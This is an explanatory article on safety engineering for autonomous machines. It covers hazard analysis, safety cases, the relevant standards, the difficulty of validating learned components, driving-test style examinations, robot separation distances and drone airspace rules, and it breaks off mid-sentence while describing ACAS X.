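# Autonomous-System Safety: Which Problems Engineering Can Solve and Which Remain Unsolved

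## What autonomous systems are and how engineers argue that a machine is safe

Autonomous-system safety is the part of engineering that deals with harm from machines that act in the physical world without a person continuously at the controls, such as self-driving cars, drones, and factory and warehouse robots. It grew out of system safety, the older discipline used for airliners, railways and nuclear reactors, and still uses most of its vocabulary and procedures. Two things are new: a car on a city street meets far more kinds of events than a train on a fenced track, and neural networks now do jobs that used to require human sight. Ordinary engineering can solve some of the resulting problems. Others have solutions that cost more than a project can afford, and some have no known solution.

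The older discipline has a strong record. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### Autonomous systems and the conditions they work in

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in the physical world without continuous human control. Examples include a robotaxi that drives through a city with nobody in the driver's seat, a delivery drone that checks a garden for people before lowering a parcel, and a warehouse robot that fetches shelves while staff walk the same aisles.

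The term "autonomous" has no precise boundary. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, deliberately left it undefined in its guidance and worked from examples, since people can usually recognise an autonomous system when they see one. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) avoids the word for cars, partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as external data.

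*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes how these machines work as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In the warehouse robot, a laser scanner measures distances, software groups the readings into a shape and labels it a walking person, a planner chooses braking over steering, and the brakes engage. The scene has then changed, and the loop starts again. For safety analysis, it is useful to separate the first two steps from the last two. The robot may have a wrong picture of the aisle, or it may have the right picture and choose a bad action, and engineers look for these errors with different methods.

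Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. SAE International gives the example of a driverless truck that collects parts at a particular seaport and takes them along set roads to a depot 30 miles away, only during the day. A machine that would be dangerous elsewhere can be safe in a narrow domain. Driverless airport shuttles have run for decades because barriers keep everything else off their course. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway, which similarly benefits from physical controls on access to its tracks.

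SAE's levels of driving automation describe how a person and a car share the driving. Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises at all times. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over, because it can bring the car to a low-risk state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road a typical driver can handle. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the system is designed to do, so a higher level is not evidence that a car is safer.

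### The safety process, step by step

Harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot moving where people walk. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor injury can both be serious risks. Because no machine has zero risk, engineers aim to reduce the risk below a tolerable level, which is the level that society accepts in a given context. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft, for example, differs between airline and military service. The National Academies point out that settling this level takes a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public.

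Suppose the warehouse robot weighs 500 kg with its load and travels at 2 metres per second. (All figures for the robot are illustrative.) Engineers must make sure it does not hit a worker.

Engineers start by searching for hazards. They work down from each harm to its possible causes, and up from each component failure, such as a failed scanner, a worn brake or a lost radio link, to its effects. For the robot, the hazards might include driving into a worker, pinning a worker against a rack and dropping its load. McDermid and colleagues argue that where people are present, the search is realistic only if it is done scenario by scenario. For example, a worker might cross the aisle, another might kneel to pick up a dropped box, or an untrained visitor might stop in the middle to take a phone call.

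Engineers next estimate severity and likelihood. A half-tonne machine moving at 2 metres per second can break a leg or crush a chest, so the severity is high. To estimate the likelihood, suppose that the firm runs 50 robots, that people step into each robot's path 100 times a day, and that a robot fails to stop once in every 100,000 such encounters. The fleet has 5,000 encounters a day, so it would have one collision every 20 days. If the tolerable level is one collision in 20 years, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of 365, to about one in 36.5 million.

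From the risk the engineers derive requirements, which must be precise enough to test. One of them concerns how far ahead the robot must detect a person. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the robot needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres. The stop takes 1.3 seconds in all, and a worker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.1 metres in that time. So the requirement reads: detect any person at 3.7 metres or more, and begin braking within 0.3 seconds.

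Many industries use safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4, to grade how rigorously a safety requirement must be met. The National Academies suggest traffic lights at a junction as a candidate for level 1 and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft for level 4. A higher level requires more redundancy, stricter design rules and more thorough testing.

The team then builds the robot and divides the risk target among its parts. A second sensor that catches all but one in 365 of the scanner's misses would close the gap in the example, as long as no single cause, such as dust or a power failure, blinds both sensors at once. Other measures, such as a padded front or a lower top speed, reduce the severity of any collision that still happens.

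Verification means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Testers push a dummy into the aisle, measure the distance at which braking begins, and repeat this with full loads, worn brakes and a dirty scanner window. If the robot detects the dummy at 3.7 metres every time, it meets this requirement.

Validation checks whether the stated requirements are the right ones for the real use, and a robot that passes verification can still fail it. Suppose racks stand right at the edge of the aisle and workers step out from behind them one metre ahead of the robot. No sensor can see through the rack, so a robot that meets its 3.7-metre requirement will still hit someone. A new requirement is needed: the robot must slow to 0.4 metres per second wherever a rack blocks the view. By the same formula, it then stops in 0.16 metres while the worker walks 0.8, a total of just under a metre.

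Engineers often draw this sequence as a V, with requirements and design running down the left arm and testing up the right. An error found during requirements analysis costs far less to fix than one found late. Newer schemes replace the V with a loop in which development continues after the product is in service.

The last step is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robot, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe to move shelves in this warehouse, among trained staff, at up to 2 metres per second. That claim rests on smaller ones, namely that the team has found the hazards, that a safeguard deals with each one, and that the remaining risk is tolerable. Engineers support each of these with something a sceptic can inspect, such as a hazard log, a braking calculation or a test report. Some of these claims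 are much firmer than others, because engineers can measure a braking distance, but the completeness of a hazard list rests on the judgement of the people who drew it up.

A safety case holds only for its context. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that works in a factory and in a retirement home. The machine may be physically identical, but the hazards differ, so the argument must differ too. They also add an argument about what happens outside the operational design domain, which older safety cases could often leave to a human operator. For example, someone could prop open a loading door, and a warehouse robot could roll out into a car park where there are children.

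### What a learned component changes

In a conventional design, a programmer implements the 3.7-metre requirement in a few lines of code that cut the motor power when the scanner detects an object within that distance. A reviewer can trace those lines back to the requirement and forward to the test.

The firm now finds that its robots stop for every stray carton, because a laser scanner is poor at telling a carton from a crouching person. The firm adds a camera and a neural network that detects people. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, which can number in the millions or billions, to reduce a "loss function", a score of the network's errors on labelled images.

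The specification in this procedure is, in effect, the set of images with the people marked in them, because nobody writes down what a person looks like. It therefore omits any case missing from the images. If none of them shows a worker half hidden by a trolley, a reviewer has no faulty sentence to find. Replacing the images with a written definition of "person" is also hard. Engineers can still organise the data. The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes training data, from which the developers build the component, from test data, on which they try it out, and from verification data, which people independent of the development team may use for assurance.

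Trained networks also fail differently from conventional code. When conventional code fails a test, engineers look for a defect, and fixing it eliminates that failure permanently. A trained network has an error rate even when its developers have made no mistake, and a good score on the training images does not guarantee the same score on new ones. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but according to the National Academies, they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. An error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, but safety engineers seek failure rates of one in a billion for critical subsystems.

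A reviewer also cannot trace the inside of the network to requirements line by line, because it contains no line for crouching workers, only parameters that jointly affect every output. Researchers are trying to extract causal explanations from those parameters, but for large networks inspection cannot yet reveal which situations the training missed. Repairing a line of code leaves the rest of a program unchanged, but retraining can change the network's behaviour on images it used to get right, so the old test results are no longer enough to show that it works correctly.

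Sources differ in emphasis on how much of the classical process still applies. McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety principles remain valid for autonomous systems but that engineers need to supplement them. The National Academies are more pessimistic. They say that much of the accumulated knowledge about safe software does not fit components that developers build without a specification, and that the two professions involved barely talk to each other. Both views are defensible because they concern different steps. The hazard search, the risk estimate and the safety case work for the warehouse robot with or without a neural network. With a neural network, though, engineers lose the link between a requirement and the part that is supposed to satisfy it, and verification depends on that link.

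### The main standards

Standards turn the process into obligations, and five of them come up constantly.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, such as a brake controller crashing. The second edition, published in 2018, is still in force. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL did not expect a third edition before 2027.

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. The standard, *Road vehicles* (2022), attributes these hazards to a "functional insufficiency" in the system's specification or performance. The first edition is still current, though ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

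DO-178C, from 2011, covers the development and verification of aircraft software.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The current edition, the third, from March 2023, added driverless trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. The third edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes airborne robots, medical robots and service robots within reach of the public. The Robot Report noted that the revision incorporated a formerly separate specification for robots that work alongside people.

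A robotaxi developer needs several of these standards at once. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and adds UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 to address what those two do not cover. Learned components fit poorly into this set of standards. According to the National Academies, many current safety standards do not address machine learning directly, and in some fields the standards forbid certain uses of it.

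## How to tell a solvable safety problem from a costly or an unsolved one

A developer who applies the standards to a learned component ends up with a list of gaps. A competent team could close some of them in a few months, but there are others that nobody knows how to start closing.

### The 2018 scale

*The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (2018) proposes sorting unsolved safety problems into three "horizons": those engineers are "quite close to solving", those with no clear solution, and those that may be impossible to solve. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks wrote the paper for a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club that was about to start drafting guidance for developers.

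The running example is a fictitious medical device. A scanner takes an image of a patient, conventional software prepares the image, and a neural network gives one of three verdicts. "Re-Image" means that another scan is needed, "Treatment" starts a course of treatment with unpleasant and possibly serious side effects, and "All-Clear" means that no further action is needed. The developers freeze the network after training, so the same image always produces the same verdict.

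The device has a far easier job than a car, with one kind of input and three possible outputs. The paper argues that if engineers cannot make it demonstrably safe, they may have little chance with cars. But the device is harder in one respect, because a car can often stop when its system is uncertain, while none of the device's outputs is always safe. Even Re-Image delays treatment for a patient who needs it and causes needless worry for a healthy one.

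The paper's main example of a nearly solved problem is checking that the scans arriving at the hospital resemble the ones the developers used for training and testing. The two sets can differ in three ways. The images may change, perhaps because the hospital adjusts its scanner (covariate shift). The share of patients who need treatment may change, for instance when the hospital starts screening healthy people (prior probability shift). Or the correct decision for a given image may change because doctors revise their criteria for treatment (concept shift). Statisticians have techniques for detecting each of these changes, but nobody had settled how to apply them adequately where lives depend on the result. The paper predicted that developers would work this out while building products and negotiating with regulators over what to accept.

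Validating the trained network was harder, and Alexander and colleagues saw no clear way to do it. A separate team should test the network on separate data, but it is unclear how different the data must be. Scans taken at the same hospital a month later may share all the quirks of the training set. The testers also need a list of typical errors to look for. Programmers have such lists for conventional code, which include errors such as arithmetic overflow, but the working group knew of no generally accepted list for neural networks. The group assigned these questions to applied research of the kind funded by the government agency Innovate UK.

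They put systems that keep learning while in service at the hardest end of the scale, because such a system could learn harmful behaviour after its last test. They wanted the guidance to state unequivocally that nobody can currently solve this problem, so that developers would not waste effort on it, and they looked to basic research funded by the research councils for a solution. They also warned that solving only the easiest problems would probably not let anyone safely deploy "anything of note".

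### Distance from a solution, and cost

The 2018 scale measures how far away a solution is, which can differ a good deal from how much it would cost. Alexander and colleagues noted that popular neural-network libraries were not developed with the rigorous processes that safety-critical software requires. They classed this as a problem with no clear solution, yet called it "a marketplace problem rather than a technical one". Programmers know how to write high-integrity software, but nobody had paid them to write neural-network libraries that way.

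Cost can also prevent a problem from being solved even when engineers know how to solve it. One proposal is for a doctor to check a regular sample of the network's diagnoses. That is easy to arrange, but it only shows how often the doctor and the network disagree. To find out which of them was right, the hospital would have to follow patients for years and record who fell ill after an All-Clear. This method is well understood, but a small manufacturer may be unable to afford it.

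Three working definitions, which come from neither the 2018 paper nor any standard, take cost into account:

- An engineering problem is a safety problem for which a known method reaches the required level if enough ordinary engineering work is done.
- A resource-intensive problem has a known method too, but its cost in data, testing or computing is at or beyond what a project can pay.
- An unsolved problem is one for which no known method reaches the required level, whatever anyone spends.

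Most problems that the 2018 paper describes as close to a solution are engineering problems, with exceptions such as the long patient study. Problems with no clear solution in 2018 are costly if a method exists but is expensive, and unsolved if no method exists. Building the missing software library, for example, is costly for a single start-up but would be ordinary engineering if an industry shared the cost. Unsolved problems include those that may have no solution at all and those that a good idea might solve next year.

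### Four tests for placing a problem

Four questions are enough to place most problems:

1. Is there an agreed requirement?
2. Is there a method?
3. Does the method reach the required level as resources grow?
4. Is there an argument that no method can?

Nobody can say whether a method is good enough without an agreed requirement. British regulators are still working on one for self-driving vehicles. Their draft would require the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). Engineers cannot test against that standard until someone defines it as rates for particular kinds of harm.

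The question about growing resources is the one that people most often skip. Take the warehouse robot, whose failure rate has to fall from one in 100,000 encounters to one in 36.5 million. Suppose that every failure is a miss by the laser scanner, and that the firm fits *n* identical scanners. If each misses a person with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a cloud of dust blinds all of them at once with probability *c*, the chance that the robot misses the person is roughly

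*P* = *c* + *pⁿ*

If *p* is one in 100,000 and *c* is one in 10 million, a second scanner brings *P* down to about one in 10 million, which is still nearly four times too high. Buying more scanners of the same kind would barely lower it, because the dust accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. A different kind of sensor that works through dust would lower *c*.

Some arguments that a safety problem cannot be solved are physical, as with the rack that blocks the robot's view. Others are logical. Alexander and colleagues describe safety arguments as inherently incomplete with respect to "unknown unknowns", since nobody can show that a list of hazards includes the ones nobody has thought of. If an impossibility argument holds, the project should stop looking for a method and change the requirement or the setting. Many such arguments rule out only one method, so the project should first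 check how much the argument covers.

The warehouse robot is the easy case because engineering can make it stop for workers in this warehouse. The requirement is a target failure rate, and two different sensors and a brake bring the robot's failure rate below it. The blind corner is the only place where the robot could not stop in time, and slowing down there solves that.

Validating the medical network is a disputed problem. The hospital must first agree on separate limits for missed treatments, needless treatments and needless repeat scans. The network can be tested on old scans whose outcomes are on record, but opinions differ on whether that method reaches the required level. Alexander and colleagues think the worst single failure here, one unnecessary death, is mild compared with that of a vehicle full of passengers. They doubt that statistics will ever suffice for vehicles, because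 of the volume of data required, and they look to mathematical analysis of the network. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, were less worried about volume, because fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt was shifting to other parts of the process, such as the "test oracle", meaning whatever decides if each output was correct.

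For the scan reader, the oracle is the patient's record. Suppose the hospital tolerates one missed treatment in 10,000 scans, but one record in 200 contains a wrong diagnosis. Even a perfect network would then disagree with the records about 50 times in 10,000, and these false errors would hide a real one. More records of the same quality would not help. Second opinions and years of follow-up would help but cost money, so for one hospital with fixed equipment the problem is resource-intensive. If the manufacturer wants to sell to every hospital, including those that will later buy scanners not yet designed, no archive can represent the images those scanners will produce. Validation is then unsolved, though nobody has shown that it is impossible.

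### Being safe and showing it

The four questions have to be asked twice, once about making a system safe and once about showing that it is safe, and the answers often differ. For example, a flight-control program might contain no faults and run for forty years without failing, even though nobody could have demonstrated this before its first flight.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often showing that software meets them than building software that does. Their concern was aircraft equipment whose probability of failure had to stay below one in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of operation. Their unkind paraphrase of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, was that nobody could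 prove such a figure and that the software would be certified by some other, insufficient method.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and found that the message still held and that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands. The limit for a newer reactor design proposed in Britain was one failure in a billion demands.

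Good development practice does not close this gap, because careful design and review make a program more likely to be free of faults but do not establish how often it will fail if it has some. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want every claim to come with a stated confidence, as in "fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, with 95 percent confidence". Other writers said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, which they denied. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, so the same claim can be feasible to support for a small protection system but not for air traffic control.

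*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the circular problem this creates for self-driving cars. Only large-scale service can produce enough data for high confidence in their safety, but a developer cannot justify large-scale service without that confidence. Koopman and Wagner propose deploying on a reasonable expectation of safety, supported by as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture, and close monitoring of near misses in service. This policy manages the demonstration problem without solving it, and other road users bear part of the risk while the data are collected. Koopman and Wagner also warn developers not to set low initial standards on the promise that later updates will fix the bugs.

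### Changing the class by narrowing the domain

Whether a safety problem is solved depends on where the system operates. The scan reader receives images only from approved scanners, whereas a car's camera records whatever is in the street. Narrowing the operational design domain can therefore move a problem from one class to another without any advance in technology.

Restricting a machine's environment can turn an unsolved safety problem into an engineering problem. On an open street, a machine must detect every person in its path, including people who are wearing costumes, carrying mattresses or lying down, and no known method does this as reliably as safety engineers want. If a warehouse requires everyone on the floor to wear a vest with a reflective tag, the robot only needs to detect tags. Engineers can specify the tag, measure how often the sensor misses one, and add a second sensor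 if the rate is too high.

However, part of the difficulty is now controlling who enters, because a visitor without a tagged vest puts the robot outside its domain. If a locked gate keeps such visitors out, conventional engineering protects this boundary too, but the original problem returns if the robot has to notice by itself that somebody has no tag.

A narrow domain helps most when something simpler than the learned component, such as a gate, keeps the system inside it. Cars rarely have such a safeguard, and Koopman and Wagner list as a fundamental uncertainty that a car may be unable to detect that it has left its domain, or is about to, when something unforeseen happens. Regulators want cars to have this ability anyway. The National Law Review reports that the British draft principles call for a vehicle that recognises its limits and has a strategy for when it may exceed them. The 2022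 guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club likewise asks developers to ensure that a system tolerates inputs inconsistent with its training, although the group does not yet regard its objectives as proven through use.

### Invalid solutions, and the case of the driving test

Alexander and colleagues also listed proposals they consider invalid or oversold. One is to drive cars until they have enough miles to prove statistically that they are safe. They call this plausible in theory but invalid in practice, partly because miles driven before a software change no longer count as evidence after it. Another is to generate explanations of a network's individual decisions. These help developers and accident investigators, but no human could inspect enough of them to gain confidence in the system's overall behaviour.

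The proposal that appeals most to the public is to test machines as we test people. In 2018, Vint Cerf asked in Communications of the ACM why a self-driving car should not have to pass a test as he does. He disclosed that he worked for Google, a sister company of the robotaxi developer Waymo. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reported a similar call from an expert.

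The argument for certification starts with how society licenses human drivers. People take a short test that samples a few situations, and we accept it because a person who copes with those will usually cope with others. A machine can pass the same test. If it also carries its skill over to new situations as a person does, its pass means as much as a person's, and it should get a licence.

Alexander and colleagues reject the premise about carrying skill over. Training courses and examinations work because of how people interpolate and extrapolate from what they have learned, and adversarial examples suggest that machine-learning algorithms do so differently. An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that causes a large change in the output, one that no human would produce. For example, a network may label an image correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks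 the same to us. They conclude that machines would at least need radically different examinations, and that at worst examining them may not be feasible at all.

Koopman and Wagner point out that a driving licence also depends on a minimum age, supervised instruction and compulsory insurance, which together cover the judgement that the test barely samples. They know of no test that measures the equivalent maturity in a machine. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) make the same point about pilots in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Examiners do not check whether a pilot wants to stay alive or will notice that a vibration feels wrong, because nearly everyone does. A written exam works for people because their memory is limited and they have to work out some of the answers, but software could store every answer and be unable to apply any of them.

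Licensing tests can be only a small part of why most licensed human drivers drive safely. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (McLachlan, 2022) quotes an older finding that no licensing test can screen out likely crashers without also refusing very many applicants who would never have an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 applicants are dangerous. A test that fails 90 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else stops 9 dangerous drivers and 99 safe ones.

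The case for examinations has improved since 2018, mainly because researchers have designed examinations for machines. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills such as following a car and turning left across traffic. To create the test cases for a car cutting in, they extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a driving dataset and graded each case by how hard the system would have to brake, compared with human drivers. They ran every case three times and counted a collision in any run as a failure.

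Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It hit nobody in 50 cases where a person used a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 26 of 33 cases where the person crossed elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ in more than the presence of a crosswalk. Still, an examiner who had watched only the crosswalk cases would have badly misjudged how this system handles pedestrians, as critics of examination would predict.

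*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of this work, calls the skills part a "Driver Licensing Test" and argues that predetermined scenarios are insufficient for systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. It therefore adds a second part, in which the system makes whole trips through simulated traffic with extra dangerous encounters, and a statistical correction recovers the normal crash rate. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that nobody had designed a scenario to find and that its developers then fixed.

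These results support using an examination to screen out systems that are not ready. Failing is strong evidence that a system is not ready, and a simulated test is cheap enough to repeat after a software update. Passing is much weaker evidence of readiness, because the 14 skills correspond to crash types that made up 63.3 percent of recorded crashes in one Michigan county, and the test covered only daytime driving in fair weather at up to 30 miles per hour. Autoware's poor score also reveals little about commercial robotaxis, which the paper acknowledges may perform better.

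Fisher and colleagues also suggest using human licences as a source of requirements. Engineers would list everything that a licence tests or assumes, then decide how to check each item in a machine. Simulation can test the fine control needed to land an aircraft. To check knowledge of the rules, engineers would run scenarios in which the machine has to apply them, or prove mathematically that it always applies them. The list would also have to include common sense, which nobody has a good test for.

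Regulators have moved towards using tests as one requirement among several. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026. The rules take effect in January 2027 and require manufacturers to combine rigorous testing with audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording.

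## Safety problems that engineering has solved in bounded settings

Robots, drones and cars each have at least one serious safety problem that a competent team can now solve with a known method. A robot arm can share a floor with workers without hitting them, a drone can stay inside an agreed volume of airspace, and a driverless car can still brake after one of its brake controllers fails. These solutions work only under certain conditions, which help explain why other problems are so much harder.

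### How far a robot must stay from a person

Factories traditionally kept robot arms behind fences. Without a fence, engineers need a rule for when the arm has to stop. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots working alongside people that ISO 10218 absorbed in 2025, uses a "protective separation distance". *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes this as the shortest distance allowed between any dangerous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. It is a sum:

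*Sₚ* = *Sₕ* + *Sᵣ* + *Sₛ* + *C* + *Z*

The table shows the calculation for an arm that moves at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. These figures are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sₕ* | What the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| *Sᵣ* | What the robot covers while reacting | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
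| *Sₛ* | The robot's stopping distance | measured | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | from the sensor's data | 0.20 m |
| *Z* | Uncertainty about where the person and the robot are | from the sensors' data | 0.10 m |
| *Sₚ* | Total | | 1.19 m |

The person's own movement makes up more than half of the total. Better brakes would shorten both the arm's stopping distance and the distance the person covers before it stops. If the arm stopped in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.3, its stopping distance would shrink to about 0.05 metres, the person would cover 0.32 metres less, and the total would fall to 0.77 metres.

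The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from another standard, ISO 13855, according to *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022). Engineers use it when they do not measure the person's speed. The 3.7 metres for the warehouse robot was calculated the same way, but without the allowances for reach and measurement error.

The calculated distance depends heavily on the inputs. The vision-based system, which used a small arm moving at half a metre per second, needed about 0.8 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 metres for a larger arm, the UR10e, moving at 5 metres per second. That figure leaves out the reach allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position. It also assumes that the arm stops within 0.05 metres in 0.1 seconds, although an arm braking evenly from 5 metres per second would travel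 0.25 metres in that time. An engineer can measure the actual stopping distance in an afternoon by triggering the emergency stop with the heaviest load attached.

A robot that stops dead whenever someone comes within 1.19 metres gets little work done. Many installations therefore use the three zones that *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, in which the robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops. A finer method, which *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses, turns the rule around to find the highest safe speed *v* at the current distance *S*:

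*v* = √(*vₕ*² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C* − *Z*)) − *aT* − *vₕ*

Here *vₕ* is the person's speed, *T* the reaction time and *a* the robot's deceleration, which is 3.3 metres per second squared in the example. At 1.19 metres the formula gives back 1.0 metre per second. At 0.8 metres the arm may move at about half that speed, and at 0.46 metres it must be still.

The specification also allows a robot to touch people, provided that it moves too slowly to hurt them. Engineers set a maximum contact force *F* for each part of the body, treat that part as a spring of stiffness *k*, and calculate the speed at which a collision would reach the limit:

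*v* = (*F*/√*k*) × √(1/*mᵣ* + 1/*mₕ*)

If the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, the moving part of the robot has a mass of 10 kilograms, and the body part has a mass of 40 kilograms, the robot may move at up to 0.31 metres per second.

Both methods are manageable because the sensor doesn't have to identify what it detects. The robot treats anything that enters the zone as a person, so it also stops for cartons. Researchers can also check the separation rule automatically while a robot works. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse where a separate program monitored the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator.

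The rule depends on people behaving as expected, so the safety case includes a ban on running. Someone who runs at 4 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds the arm needs, which would raise the safe distance from 1.19 to 2.15 metres.

### Keeping a drone inside its airspace

A geofence is a boundary stored in a drone's software. The drone repeatedly compares its position from satellite navigation with the boundary, and turns back, lands or cuts its motors when it gets too close. Like the robot arm, it needs room to stop. Suppose it flies at 15 metres per second, its position is accurate to within 3 metres, and it reacts in one second and slows down at 3 metres per second squared. It then needs about 56 metres between its planned route and the edge: 3 for position error, 15 for reaction time and 37.5 for braking.

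European regulators build this margin into the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for approving drone flights that carry more than minimal risk. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

The method surrounds the planned route with two margins. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) defines the first as a "contingency volume", where a drone that has strayed must return to its route or land safely. The second is a "ground risk buffer" around that volume, where an out-of-control drone should come down. As a first estimate, operators can make the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height. Without air resistance, a drone that lost power at a height of 100 metres while flying at 15 metres per second would fall for 4.5 seconds and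 land 68 metres further on, well within the buffer. At 25 metres per second it would land 113 metres further on, so a fast drone may need a wider buffer.

Operators also have to consider a drone that flies past the boundary without stopping. They calculate how far it could fly in three minutes at top speed, then find the average population density of the surrounding area out to that distance or 5 kilometres, whichever is greater. If many people live there or a large crowd gathers nearby, the drone's containment system has to meet a stricter standard.

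### How SORA trades operating limits for assurance

An operator who accepts tighter limits on where and how a drone flies has to prove less about the drone. SORA lowers the burden of proof in steps. A delivery drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second can illustrate them.

The operator first finds the ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. Over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, this drone is in class 6. Each class lower means roughly a tenth as many people at risk. The operator then finds the air risk class, which ranges from *a*, for airspace that crewed aircraft almost never use, to *d*, for the busiest airspace. In this example, the route is in class *b*, where an encounter with a crewed aircraft is unlikely but possible.

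A table combines the ground and air classes into a "specific assurance and integrity level", or SAIL, from I to VI. Ground class 6 and air class *b* give SAIL V, so the drone's design needs a type certificate, the formal approval of a model of aircraft. Getting one is a serious obstacle for a small manufacturer.

The operator can avoid it by flying over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. This lowers the ground class to 4 and the level to SAIL III, where the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone complies. Or the operator can keep the suburban route and fit a parachute. If the parachute meets the highest standard of evidence, it lowers the ground class by two points, which also leads to SAIL III. EASA must then verify the parachute system, but it no longer has to certify the whole aircraft. The operator must also recalculate the buffer,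 since a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind.

The trade has limits. In air class *d* the result is SAIL VI however empty the ground is, and a final ground class above 7 puts the flight outside the method. SORA's levels are also less exact than the robot's 1.19 metres. EASA says they are not quantitative and that a special event can invalidate the assumptions about air traffic. SORA counts only deaths among people not involved in the flight, so a drone that might damage a power station needs a separate assessment.

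### Avoiding other aircraft

A pilot avoids collisions partly by looking out of the window. A drone beyond its operator's sight needs a detect-and-avoid system instead, although EASA cites parts of northern Sweden as airspace so empty that a drone needs none. The air risk class determines how good the system must be. In quiet airspace below 500 feet, EASA expects most avoidance manoeuvres to be a rapid descent to a height where crewed aircraft never fly.

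Avoiding collisions in busier airspace requires more careful decisions. The best-developed method for making them is ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ACAS Xa is meant to succeed the system that airliners carry today, ACAS Xu is for larger drones, and ACAS sXu is for small ones.

Engineers compute the decisions in advance. A simplified vertical version describes an encounter by the height difference between the aircraft, their climb rates, the seconds left until their paths cross, and the instruction currently in force. The engineers divide each quantity into steps, which gives a large table of possible situations. They assign a high cost to a collision and small costs to giving an instruction or reversing one. Then they start at the moment when the paths cross, where the cost of each situation is known, and work backwards one second at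 a time:

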